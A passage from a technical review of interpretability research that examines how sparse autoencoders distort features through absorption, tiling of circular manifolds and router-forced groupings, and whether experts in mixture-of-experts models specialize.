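on the inputs where latent 1 is off. If latent 2 fires only when latent 1 does, then z₂ is always 0 on these inputs and the expression is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction. The honest code for "lion" fails because its latents are perpendicular. The absorbed code passes, since its "lion" latent fires while "starts with L" is off.

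Absorption and the splitting of hierarchies therefore persist at the optimum. Both replace nested features with exclusive categories, so the absence of nested latents in an SAE of this kind is not evidence about whether the base model represents a hierarchy.

Dorrell checked whether an SAE trained on GPT-2 small met the condition. On the type of text used for training, none of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was on whenever one grammatical latent was on. A researcher working only with French text might mistake this pair for a hierarchy, although the nesting disappears on the type of text used for training.

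Two further distortions also persist at the optimum:

- **Latents for combinations.** If "red" and "triangle" are independent and perpendicular, a separate "red triangle" latent reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.41 whenever both are present. With enough latents, splitting continues until every direction in which the data lie has its own latent, except for activations that are too close to the constant b to need one.
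- **Opposite pairs.** When codes cannot be negative, a single property that is active more than half the time can end up with two latents that point in opposite directions. In Gemma 2, Sun and colleagues found such pairs among latents that were on for 10% to 50% of tokens. The pairs disappeared in SAEs that allowed negative values.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, the mixed solution has a lower error than the true features at the same L0. The mixing is therefore also not a training failure, and only changing the L0 removes it.

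*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes solutions where training gets stuck. In its simplest example, two perpendicular features never occur together, and an SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Latent 1 fires for both features and always reconstructs their average, while latent 2 never fires. The total squared error is 1, although a perfect solution exists. Small changes to latent 1's encoder alone or decoder alone do not reduce the error, and latent 2 receives no training signal because it is always off. Such spurious minima exist for many groupings of features, so a latent that responds to two unrelated things may result from training getting stuck.

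A common remedy is to restart inactive latents in directions that the SAE reconstructs poorly. Tang and colleagues found that this lowered the final loss of an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B. They also propose feature anchoring, which keeps some latents close to known directions. On artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, BatchTopK recovered 89% of the other features with anchoring, up from 85% without it. These data are much less crowded than the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions on which BatchTopK had recovered almost no features.

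Tang and colleagues also attribute absorption to spurious minima, but their loss has no sparsity penalty, so it omits the sparsity gain in the "lion" example. With a penalty, the absorbed code is better than the unabsorbed one, so escaping a poor minimum would not eliminate absorption.

Trained SAEs can also end up far from both the true features and the predicted optimum. Plascencia planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, made some of them children of others, and trained 200 ReLU SAEs. None recovered the full set of features, and none had a latent that merged a pair as the theory predicts. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing, and in 3,300 further runs with a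 more usual training procedure, no SAE recovered all the features or merged a pair.

These SAEs had no mechanism for restarting inactive latents, and about six to eight features were usually active at once in only 64 dimensions. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the large number of features or the training procedure is the cause. Theories of the optimum therefore explain absorption in small simulations and are consistent with Dorrell's check on GPT-2, but they do not reliably predict what an SAE will learn from crowded data.

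## Circles broken into separate features and reassembled

Most of the planted features in the tests above were single directions. Language models also represent some properties as curves, such as a ring for the days of the week, and an SAE can only approximate a curve by combining directions. It usually divides the curve among latents that each fire on one stretch of it. Researchers have tried to reassemble such curves from which latents fire together and which exclude each other, but the SAE's selection rule also affects these patterns.

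### Why more latents fit a circle better

Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Two perpendicular directions could describe every point if their values could be negative. Most SAEs don't allow negative latent values, so two perpendicular latents cover only the quarter of the circle between them. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, reconstruct the whole circle exactly, with at most two active at a time.

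Adding more latents still lowers the loss. The point halfway between right and up has a value of 0.71 on each of those two latents, so its sparsity penalty is 1.41λ. A latent pointing directly at it would cost only λ. With n evenly spaced latents and an ideal encoder, the average penalty for exact reconstruction is

λ · tan(π/n)/(π/n)

which falls towards λ as n grows. The gain is larger if only one latent can fire at a time, because the SAE must then rebuild each point from the nearest direction alone.

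| Latents on the circle | Average penalty for exact reconstruction | Squared error if only one latent can fire |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27λ | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05λ | 5% |
| 24 | 1.01λ | 0.6% |

When one latent is active at a time, the arc each latent covers shrinks from 90° to 15° as the number of latents rises from 4 to 24. Tiling scores better in both columns, although the circle has no natural divisions.

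A TopK SAE is close to the situation in the last column when it has many features to represent at once. Fel and colleagues point out that spanning a curved feature takes one active latent per dimension, while a narrow latent can cover its own stretch of the feature alone. The tighter the limit on active latents, the greater the advantage of tiling the feature with narrow ones. They therefore consider the many SAE latents for curve orientations in InceptionV1, an image model, an artifact of the method. A single block in their own method covers all the orientations. The SAE doesn't invent the orientation feature, which the model does represent, but distorts it by adding boundaries.

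### How tiling can crowd out rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on this kind of circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. The loss fell slightly as they added latents and levelled off only once there were dozens.

Their concern was that an SAE might spend its latents on tiling instead of finding new features. To study this, they assumed that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and has nᵢ of the N latents, the expected loss is

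Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

where Lᵢ is the loss on inputs that contain only that feature. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, so if all features are like this, the best SAE finds the N most common ones. A manifold can keep using more latents. Dividing a common circle a little more finely may then reduce the loss more than finding a rare feature would.

The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

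N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues then measured how the loss falls on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and some spheres could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, which would be four for a circle. They consider this case more realistic because features also vary in intensity.

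The likely reason is that a ReLU latent can only be narrow at one radius. A latent whose threshold lets it fire within 22.5° of its direction at radius 1 fires within 62° at radius 2 and never fires at radius 0.5. But if TopK's scores have no added constants, doubling the radius doubles every score, so TopK selects the same latents and the errors in the table's last column apply at every radius. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK.

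The researchers leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the firing rates of latents fell as a power of their rank, with exponents between 0.57 and 0.74. The researchers read this as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these values would make α negative, which points towards the harmless case if the model still applies. Firing rates are also a poor guide to feature frequencies because absorption and tiling both change how often latents fire.

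Heavy tiling should also produce latents with nearly identical directions. Few latents in the Gemma SAEs had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE the researchers examined more closely, those neighbours never fired. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE for InceptionV1, but some may have been duplicates. This check can detect only very fine tiling, because neighbours on a circle reach a similarity of 0.97 only with about 26 latents. Seven latents, one for each day of the week, would have neighbours at 0.62.

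### Capture, shattering and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. Shattering and dilution are forms of tiling.

| | Latents used | What fires at one point | Relation between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | No more than the dimensions the manifold spans | The same group everywhere | They fire together |
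| Shattering | Many | One or a few latents specific to that region | They exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many | Several latents, which change gradually along the manifold | Some fire together, others exclude each other |

The researchers tested this on artificial data with 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, 3 to 25 of them active at a time. For each manifold, they measured how much of its contribution the SAE could rebuild from only as many latents as the manifold has dimensions.

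This score was highest at around k = 4. At lower k, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and at higher k, many redundant latents fired for each point. Even at k = 4, the SAEs cannot capture the manifolds completely, because four active latents cannot span four manifolds that mostly need at least two dimensions each. Latent values also cannot be negative, so two perpendicular latents rebuild only half the variance of a circle centred on the origin, however well the SAE selects them. Some of the SAEs' failure to capture manifolds therefore follows from their design.

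Bhalla and colleagues studied a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 19. They wrote prompts that varied one property at a time, such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", and plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variation. The days of the week formed a ring, years a helix and temperatures a line. These plots didn't use an SAE, so no selection rule could have produced the shapes. Moving an activation along these shapes changed the model's output smoothly.

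They then analysed SAEs of five designs. All of them needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than the manifold has dimensions, which the researchers interpret as dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired at ten-year intervals and so tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind this work, gives the example of two temperature latents. One, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the range, and the other, for extreme heat, fires at the opposite end. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the latents belong to one scale.

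Latents from different SAEs matched only weakly in direction, but their combined activity along a given manifold matched closely. This shows that the boundaries between latents depend on the SAE more than the overall shape does. The agreement is not independent evidence for the manifold, because all the SAEs reconstructed the same activations, and good reconstruction preserves whatever shape they have.

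### Regrouping latents by their couplings

To find manifolds without knowing them in advance, Bhalla and colleagues group latents by their firing patterns:

1. Record each latent i as sᵢ = +1 if it is on and −1 if it is off, ignoring how strongly it fires.
2. Fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to these patterns.
3. Take the absolute value of each coupling and search for groups of strongly coupled latents with Louvain, a standard module-finding algorithm.
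4. Check whether a few dimensions account for most of the variation in each group's codes, and inspect the resulting shape.

The Ising model gives each pattern of latents the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ adjusts for how often latent i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j depend on each other when the other latents are held fixed. If Jᵢⱼ is −0.5, switching latent j on multiplies the odds that latent i is on by e⁻², or about 0.14. Fitting all the couplings jointly is too slow, so the researchers predict each latent from the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings.

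Holding the other latents fixed can reveal exclusions that ordinary correlations miss. Suppose a "calendar" latent fires on 1,000 of a million tokens, and one of seven day latents fires on each of those 1,000. The Monday and Thursday latents each fire about 143 times. If they were independent across all million tokens, they would overlap about 0.02 times, so finding no overlap would be almost no evidence of exclusion. But if they were independent within the 1,000 calendar tokens, they would overlap about 20 times, so finding no overlap there is strong evidence that they exclude each other.

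In the artificial data, the groups matched the known manifolds, most clearly with about 8 to 16 active latents. Decoding through each group also recovered the manifolds' shapes. In Llama, the researchers first took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and tested how well five similarity measures separated the three sets. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires when another does) separated them most clearly. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation failed to separate them.

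That comparison is weak evidence for the method, because the nine latents came from three different topics and any measure that detects topics could separate them. Conditional co-activation also worked about as well as the Ising model, so the result doesn't show that couplings are necessary. The researchers then applied the whole procedure to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. It found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call such regrouping "possible but unreliable", partly because many latents respond to several things. Concepts that often occur together can make the grouping even less reliable.

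### What inhibition between latents can show

The method treats strong inhibition as a sign that latents cover different parts of the same manifold, but mutually exclusive categories also produce strong inhibition. If the calendar latent were replaced with one for computer code, and the seven days with seven programming languages, the on/off patterns and couplings would be identical, even though programming languages have no natural order around a circle. Strong inhibition within a shared context therefore suggests a set of alternatives, which need not form a continuous shape.

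Absorption can have the same effect, since it stops latents such as "lion" and "starts with L" from firing together.

Dilution leaves a more specific pattern, in which neighbouring latents on a circle fire together and distant ones exclude each other. The signs of the couplings could then help reconstruct the order of the latents, but the search for groups discards them when it takes absolute values.

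So the evidence for a manifold has to come mostly from the final step, where the choice of what to inspect matters. Suppose seven equally common latents divide a circle perfectly and fire one at a time with the same strength. Their codes vary equally in six dimensions, just as they would for seven unrelated categories, so the codes alone give no sign of a circle. Only the latents' directions distinguish the two cases, because they lie in one plane for the circle but could be mutually perpendicular for the categories. This fits the researchers' finding that projecting activations onto the space spanned by a group's directions showed the days and colours most faithfully.

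The circles can also be checked against labels that the method was not given. Seven points can be arranged around a ring in 360 ways, counting rotations and reflections as the same, so the days of the week are unlikely to fall in calendar order by chance. The newly discovered uncertainty group has no comparable fixed order to check against, so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

### The correlation that TopK forces

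TopK makes latents compete, so it could produce inhibition without any manifold. The small negative correlation mentioned earlier follows from a short calculation. Suppose that exactly k of N interchangeable latents are on for every input. Let bᵢ be 1 when latent i is on and 0 otherwise. The sum of all the bᵢ is always k, so its variance is zero. If each bᵢ has variance v and each pair has covariance c, then

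Nv + N(N − 1)c = 0

and the correlation between any two latents is

c/v = −1/(N − 1)

The number of active latents, k, cancels out.

| Competing latents | Forced correlation |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.17 |
| 512, as in the artificial tests | −0.002 |
| 16,000 | −0.00006 |

When two latents compete for one active slot, one is active exactly when the other is not, whatever the data. This effect is too small to matter with 16,000 latents, where it produces a correlation of only about 1/16,000 in magnitude. The sampling error of a correlation is about 1/√T for T independent tokens, so reducing the error to that size would take around 256 million tokens.

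But latents in a real SAE are not interchangeable, so N should count only those with a realistic chance of firing. If 12 similar latents compete for the last few places on a token about dates, the forced correlation within that context is −0.09. An Ising model can detect this type of local dependence.

Competition among latents also affects Ising couplings differently from ordinary correlations, so a pair with a negligible correlation may still have a non-negligible coupling. When exactly k latents are always on, the states of all but one determine the last, however many latents there are. The Ising model can reproduce this rule only if every pair has the same negative coupling and its magnitude grows without limit. The penalty in the fitting procedure prevents that growth, and may remove the effect altogether when there are many latents.

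Such a uniform background would not create separate groups, because it couples every latent equally to all the others. It could still affect how researchers classify a group. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish shattering from dilution by averaging the signs of the couplings, ignoring their size. If competition made every coupling slightly negative, a large random set of unrelated latents would count as a shattered manifold.

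Competition is therefore a poor explanation for the groups in the artificial data, which matched the known manifolds. It is also unlikely to explain the groups in Llama, because BatchTopK does not fix the number of active latents per token. Competition alone could produce the same signal if a few latents shared a nearly fixed number of active slots, either throughout the SAE or in a particular context. Researchers could test this by keeping the encoder's scores but replacing TopK with a fixed threshold for each latent. Any inhibition that disappeared would have come from competition.

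### The missing null and a test on attention heads

Bhalla and colleagues checked their method against planted groups and known manifolds, but they report no null model for the regrouping, such as a run on shuffled codes, on an SAE fitted to a random network, or on exclusive categories that form no manifold. The planted groups show that the method can find manifolds when they exist, but not how often it finds one where none exists. Fel and colleagues did test the finer pattern in their curve-orientation block by sending matched noise through the same trained block, and the pattern disappeared.

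A null baseline matters here because there are so many pairs of latents. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and 64 active on average, a typical latent fires on about 0.2% of tokens. Two independent latents would coincide about four times in a million tokens, with a 2% chance of never coinciding in a sample that size. About 12 million of the 537 million pairs would therefore appear mutually exclusive by chance. The penalty should remove most of these couplings, but it would also remove real exclusions supported by equally little data. Shuffling the codes while preserving each latent's firing rate and the number active per token would show how many groups survive by chance.

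A related study, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026), did include a null and also tested whether the base model uses the groups. It applied the same type of couplings to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head counted as on when its largest attention weight was above its own median. Xu then disabled each group and compared the damage with that from disabling five random sets of the same size.

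In two ordinary language models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, disabling each of the four groups tested did more damage than disabling random sets, although one effect was weak. Disabling ten heads in OLMo reduced its accuracy from 28% to 10%, while disabling random sets slightly improved its loss. Xu used known types of heads to choose among the clusterings and candidate groups, so the procedure was not fully blind.

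The result was different in OLMoE, a model that routes tokens to experts. Xu divided 2,000 texts into four sets by their routing and fitted the couplings separately in each. In one set, the agreement between the groups and known types of heads was 0.19. In a null test with ten random divisions of the texts, the best scores averaged 0.085 and none exceeded 0.15. Disabling the most isolated group from this set was expected to worsen the model's predictions, but it improved them, even on the texts where Xu had found the group.

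Xu states that these results do not test manifolds in SAEs. Each head was on for half the inputs, whereas SAE latents are mostly off. This difference may be why mutual information, a simpler measure, matched the known types of heads about twice as well as the Ising couplings did. The OLMoE result still applies to couplings in general, because couplings describe only which units are active together, not what the model does with them.

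## Groups created by routers

SAEs that divide their latents among experts produce clean groups for any base model. Many large language models also have their own routers. The experts in these models are real parts of the network, but the tokens sent to an expert may have nothing meaningful in common.

### How a Switch SAE works

The router of a Switch SAE, described earlier, sends each activation x to the most probable of N experts. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, expert i then keeps its k highest-scoring latents and decodes them. The SAE multiplies the result by pᵢ, the router's probability for that expert, and adds back a constant vector b:

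x̂ = pᵢEᵢ(x − b) + b

where Eᵢ is the small SAE of expert i. Multiplying by pᵢ lets the router learn. The choice of an expert is all or nothing and provides no gradient, but pᵢ changes smoothly with the router's weights.

Left to itself, a router may send nearly everything to a few experts. The loss therefore includes a balancing term,

N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of activations in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average probability. With eight experts, the term equals 1 if the router uses them all equally and 8 if it sends everything to one expert with full confidence. Training thus pushes the groups towards equal use, even if the base model relies on one process constantly and on another rarely.

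On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often matched the error of a TopK SAE using about a tenth of the computation.

### Latents that can never fire together

Because the router always picks one expert, latents in different experts never fire together. If a researcher links every two latents that ever do, the resulting network falls into at least N separate pieces, as long as every expert has some working latents. When the links are spread evenly over the experts, dividing the network by expert gives a modularity of

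M = N(1/N − 1/N²) = 1 − 1/N

or 0.88 for 8 experts and 0.98 for 64, far above the 0.49 of the random graph discussed earlier.

Suppose features A and B are independent and each is on for 10% of tokens. In a million tokens, each occurs 100,000 times, and they occur together 10,000 times. The counts in a co-activation table depend on where the SAE stores the two features. In the first two rows below, the router sends every token with feature A to expert 1 and every token with only B to expert 2.

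| Where the SAE stores the features | A latent fires | B latent fires | Both fire | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in expert 1, B in expert 2 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| A and a copy of B in expert 1, B in expert 2 | 100,000 | 10,000 (the copy) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| A and B in one expert, which receives all tokens with either | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

When the features are in separate experts, their latents never fire together, even though the features occur together 10,000 times. A researcher would see this as strong evidence that A and B exclude each other. If expert 1 has its own copy of B, the table wrongly suggests that B is a subcategory of A, as "beagle" is of "dog", because the copy fires only when the A latent fires.

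Only an expert that learns both features and receives all their tokens gives the right count, and even then the researcher has to count over all tokens, not just those the expert receives. Suppose this expert receives only the 190,000 tokens with at least one of the features. If A and B were independent within that set, they would fire together on about 52,600 tokens. The actual 10,000 would again suggest that A and B fire together less often than chance.

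Merging latents that point in nearly the same direction would partly solve the problem. The two B latents would then count as one latent that fires 100,000 times, including 10,000 times with A. But merging can't help when no expert has learned a copy.

### Duplicate latents and similar experts

Copies are common in practice. The researchers counted the latents in each SAE that had a near-duplicate, meaning another latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, the share was 0. In Switch SAEs with the same total of 24,576 latents, it was 5% to 10%, and lower when more latents were active at a time. The researchers estimate that strict duplicates reduce an SAE's capacity by up to 10%. If the copies come in pairs, one of each pair is still useful, so the loss would be about half the share of duplicates.

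The researchers attribute the duplicates to the fact that features can't be split perfectly into clusters that never occur together. Reconstruction gives some idea of how badly the split fits. On the main activations at layer 8 of GPT-2, a Switch SAE with eight experts explained 98.7% of the variance, and a TopK SAE with the same number of latents explained 98.9%. On the outputs of that layer's attention heads, the Switch SAE explained 80.3% and the TopK SAE 84.6%. Some of this gap may arise because Switch SAEs are harder to train, but if the features fell into separate groups, dividing them among experts should barely reduce the variance explained.

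To compare whole experts, the researchers matched each latent in one expert with the most similar latent in another and averaged the similarities. For two random blocks of latents from a TopK SAE, this average was about 0.2. They expected the same value for perfectly specialized experts, but every pair among the 16 experts they compared scored higher, so by this measure the experts overlapped more than random blocks of an SAE without a router. A few experts seemed fairly distinctive, and others were highly similar.

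A map of the same kind of SAE could still give the opposite impression. When the researchers plotted 65,000 latents in two dimensions, the encoder directions clustered by expert, but the decoder directions showed no such clear clusters. Each encoder learns only from the activations that its router sends it, so its latents may resemble each other because they all help tell those activations apart. The decoder directions represent what the latents contribute to the reconstruction, so they are the better guide to which features belong together.

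### Activating several experts at once

If the router can pick two experts, a token with features A and B can use one expert for each feature, so neither expert needs a copy of the other's feature. *Beyond Redundancy* tested this on the same layer of GPT-2, using 24,576 latents and activating two of 64, four of 128 or eight of 256 experts.

Near-duplicates became much rarer, and the error fell sharply once two experts were active. Using more than two helped little more. Compared with earlier SAEs with experts, the complete method had 99% fewer redundant latents and 24% lower error. These figures also reflect the effect of a second change, which amplifies the differences between the encoder directions within each expert.

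The researchers conclude that using several experts at once makes each one specialize. Latents became similar within experts but dissimilar between them. On 1,500 past-tense verbs, a few experts handled most of the activations, whereas an SAE with one active expert spread the verbs evenly across its experts. This test compares only learned routers, so it does not show how strongly a random router would concentrate the verbs.

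Activating several experts also weakens the forced groups without removing them. If the router picked two of 64 experts at random, latents in the same expert would have the opportunity to fire together on 1 in 32 tokens, but latents in two given experts would have it on only 1 in 2,016. More generally, suppose that the router picks e of N experts at random and that the active latents are spread randomly over them. Counting every joint firing as a link, the division by expert has a modularity of about

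M ≈ 1/e − 1/N

This is 0.48 for two of 64 experts and 0.12 for eight of 256. A researcher who finds groups in such an SAE should compare them with these values rather than with zero.

One way around the problem is to match each latent of the Switch SAE to the closest latent of a TopK SAE, which has no router, and check whether the matches for each expert's latents still fire together unusually often. Another is to train several Switch SAEs from different seeds. With N experts, unrelated features would share an expert in about 1 of N runs, so pairs that do so much more often are candidates for a real group.

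### Routers inside language models

The layers of a language model usually contain a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 32 experts in each layer and uses four per token. Experts are real parts of the model, since deleting one changes it, but researchers disagree about whether an expert has a role that people can describe, such as handling medical text.

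Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that these routers are linear. The router multiplies an activation h by a matrix P to get one score per expert. For any two activations,

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. If the activations are close together, so are their scores. This bound is loose, because P might stretch most in directions where activations hardly vary. Let Π be the projection onto the few directions that account for most of the activations. The tighter version is

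‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

The last term covers the remaining directions and is usually small. If P stretches vectors by a factor of at most 2 in the main directions, and two activations differ by 0.1 in those directions, their scores differ by at most 0.2 plus the last term. A small difference can still change the choice of expert when two experts have nearly equal scores.

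The bound applies to every linear router, including one with random weights. When the weights are drawn at random and there are two experts, two activations at an angle θ go to the same expert with probability 1 − θ/π. Activations with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would share an expert 86% of the time, and perpendicular ones 50% of the time. If texts on the same topic have similar activations, an untrained router will appear to sort texts by topic, much as k-means does.

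Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in the middle layer of five trained models. Tokens with similar activations always had similar scores, but tokens with different activations sometimes did too. The same held for whole passages. A mathematical text and a general web text had less similar activations, and used less similar experts, than two texts from the same source. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call similar activations both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their bound and plots support only sufficiency.

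They conclude that specialization comes from how the model arranges its activations, not from the routing mechanism. But these causes are hard to separate because the router and the activations develop together during training. The activations may have moved apart partly because the router sends them to different experts.

The balancing loss also affects what experts respond to. Wang and colleagues model each activation as a shared vector μ plus an individual part, and show that experts can be used evenly only if μ raises all their scores by about the same amount. Raising every score equally doesn't change which experts are chosen, so the router effectively ignores μ. In gpt-oss-20b, activations became more alike in deeper layers but the router's scores did not, because the router suppressed the shared direction. The routers in two models without a balancing loss did not suppress it.

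This may explain why Qiu and colleagues found earlier that specialization disappeared when training balanced the experts within small batches. If a small batch contains mostly one topic, that topic is part of what its activations share, and balancing trains the router not to route by it.

### Where simple descriptions of experts fail

Wang and colleagues report three cases in which expert use was counterintuitive. In the first, they took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing for each solution. When different models solved the same problem, the sets overlapped by about 60%, no more than when one model solved different problems. The overlap was higher when one model solved the same problem more than once. How a model writes therefore seems to affect expert use at least as much as which problem it is solving.

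The 60% overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how large the sets are. Two random sets would also overlap by 60% on average if each contained three quarters of the experts, but by about 33% if each contained half.

In another model, gpt-oss-20b, pairs of related prompts used almost identical experts, but expert use sometimes diverged once the model began to answer. The prompts did not show which pairs would diverge. In the later layers, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used the same experts. This overlap was partly due to the chat format, since removing the format reduced it. Keeping only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last two layers barely affected the model's predictions on prompts, but made them considerably worse on text that included answers. An expert's apparent role can thus depend on whether researchers examine prompts or complete conversations.

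Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) instead propose in *RouterInterp* that each expert specializes in many fine-grained, mostly unrelated features. One expert in their study responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs". Features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, so training may favour such combinations.

To test this, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 SAE latents that best predicted each expert's selection. They sorted the latents into about 50 clusters based on their written explanations and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 latents occupied. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. They say an expert devoted to one domain should occupy a single cluster, while random assignment would give 16.6.

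Neither reference value is quite right. A domain as broad as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so a specialized expert might span more than one. The 16.6 for random assignment is based on clusters of equal size. If five clusters held half of all the latents, random assignment would give 13.4, which is much closer to the results. Shuffling the actual latents among the experts would give a fairer baseline. The results rule out one narrow topic per expert, but they don't show how much more coherent the experts are than random groups of latents.

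The account is more convincing as a way to predict routing. Lasy and colleagues had one language model describe each expert from its latents and another predict from that description when the expert was active. On gpt-oss-20b, these predictions had an F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 when using a list of the expert's most frequent tokens and 0.26 when always predicting that the expert was active.

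Their account also suggests reading earlier findings more cautiously. Other researchers have identified experts that are used mainly for one language, or whose removal stops a model from refusing unsafe requests. These experts contribute to the behaviour, but they may also have many other roles.

### Paths through several experts

Even if single experts have mixed roles, a sequence of experts could have a specific one. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) recorded the top-scoring expert at each of nine layers in gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that took the same path. One group contained "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents 海外 and 境外. In another model, colons took visibly different paths in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times.

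Coherent groups alone are weak evidence of structure in the model. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, and the sample had 10 million tokens. Even if the routers were random, very similar activations would sometimes take the same path, while unrelated ones rarely would.

Ye and colleagues also made a more informative comparison. Any activation h splits exactly into two perpendicular parts,

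h = h_visible + h_blind

where h_visible lies in the space spanned by the rows of the router's matrix. The router multiplies h_blind by zero, so this part can't influence the choice of expert at that layer. The researchers ran k-means separately on the visible part, the blind part and the whole activation, and then grouped tokens that stayed in the same clusters across the nine layers.

At least 95% of the groups from each version were interpretable. For the blind part, ten tokens sampled from a group had only 1.1 distinct identities on average, so the groups were mostly repetitions of one token. The average was 1.4 for the whole activation and 4.3 for the visible part, so the router seems to respond to information that different words share.

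In this model, the visible part has at most 32 dimensions and the blind part has more than 2,800, so the greater variety may come just from using few dimensions rather than from what the router learned. Running the same test on a random 32-dimensional space would distinguish between these explanations. Ye and colleagues also leave open whether changing the visible part would steer the model's output in a useful way.

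### Interventions on experts

Small models allow stronger tests. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer models to add 7 to three-digit numbers, one digit at a time. For each output digit, the model must add 7, add a carried 1, or copy the input digit. The mixture-of-experts models had four experts each and used one per token.

After training, the researchers removed the feed-forward layer. Ordinary models then got 12% of the digits right, compared with 44% for the mixture-of-experts models, whose attention heads were doing more of the task. Models whose router kept its random initial weights got 49%, which was not significantly different from 44% over five seeds, so the shift did not depend on the router learning a useful way to divide the task. Models with an ordinary layer as narrow as one expert got 24%, so reduced capacity accounts for only part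 of the shift, and the rest came from dividing the tokens among experts.

The learned routers partly sorted tokens by operation. Normalized mutual information, which is 0 if expert and operation are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly, averaged 0.26 for standard experts, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across seeds. In some runs one expert received nearly all of the "add 7" tokens, while in others the router spread them out. Disabling the expert that handled most of the "add 7" tokens lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points on that operation, but by only 7 points on "add 1".

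The chance level of 0.0008 came from simulated random routing, and Smithline and Mascioli acknowledge that it is a low bar. One would expect a value this small if each token were assigned to an expert independently at random. A random linear router would probably score higher, because "add 7" occurs only at the ones position and tokens there share a position signal. The models with frozen routers could provide a much better baseline for this measure too.

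In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) intervened on language models with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads one direction and writes one direction. The researchers inspected the words that each expert promotes and judged 15% of the experts to be clear specialists and 65% moderately mixed.

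Blocking a single expert for time words reduced the probability of such words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking one for place names reduced the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking random experts had no effect, but these models use only about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token, so a random expert would nearly always have been idle. A fairer control would block another expert that was active on the same prompts. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's more specific rewriting test, replacing the output direction of the place-name expert cut the probability of place names by 46% and changed nothing on control prompts.

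The models used a router based on cosine similarity, but steering also worked with an ordinary linear router. These results are good evidence that some experts have a specific effect. But each expert writes only one direction, so it is closer to a single latent than to a module with many parts.

### Information in an expert's identity

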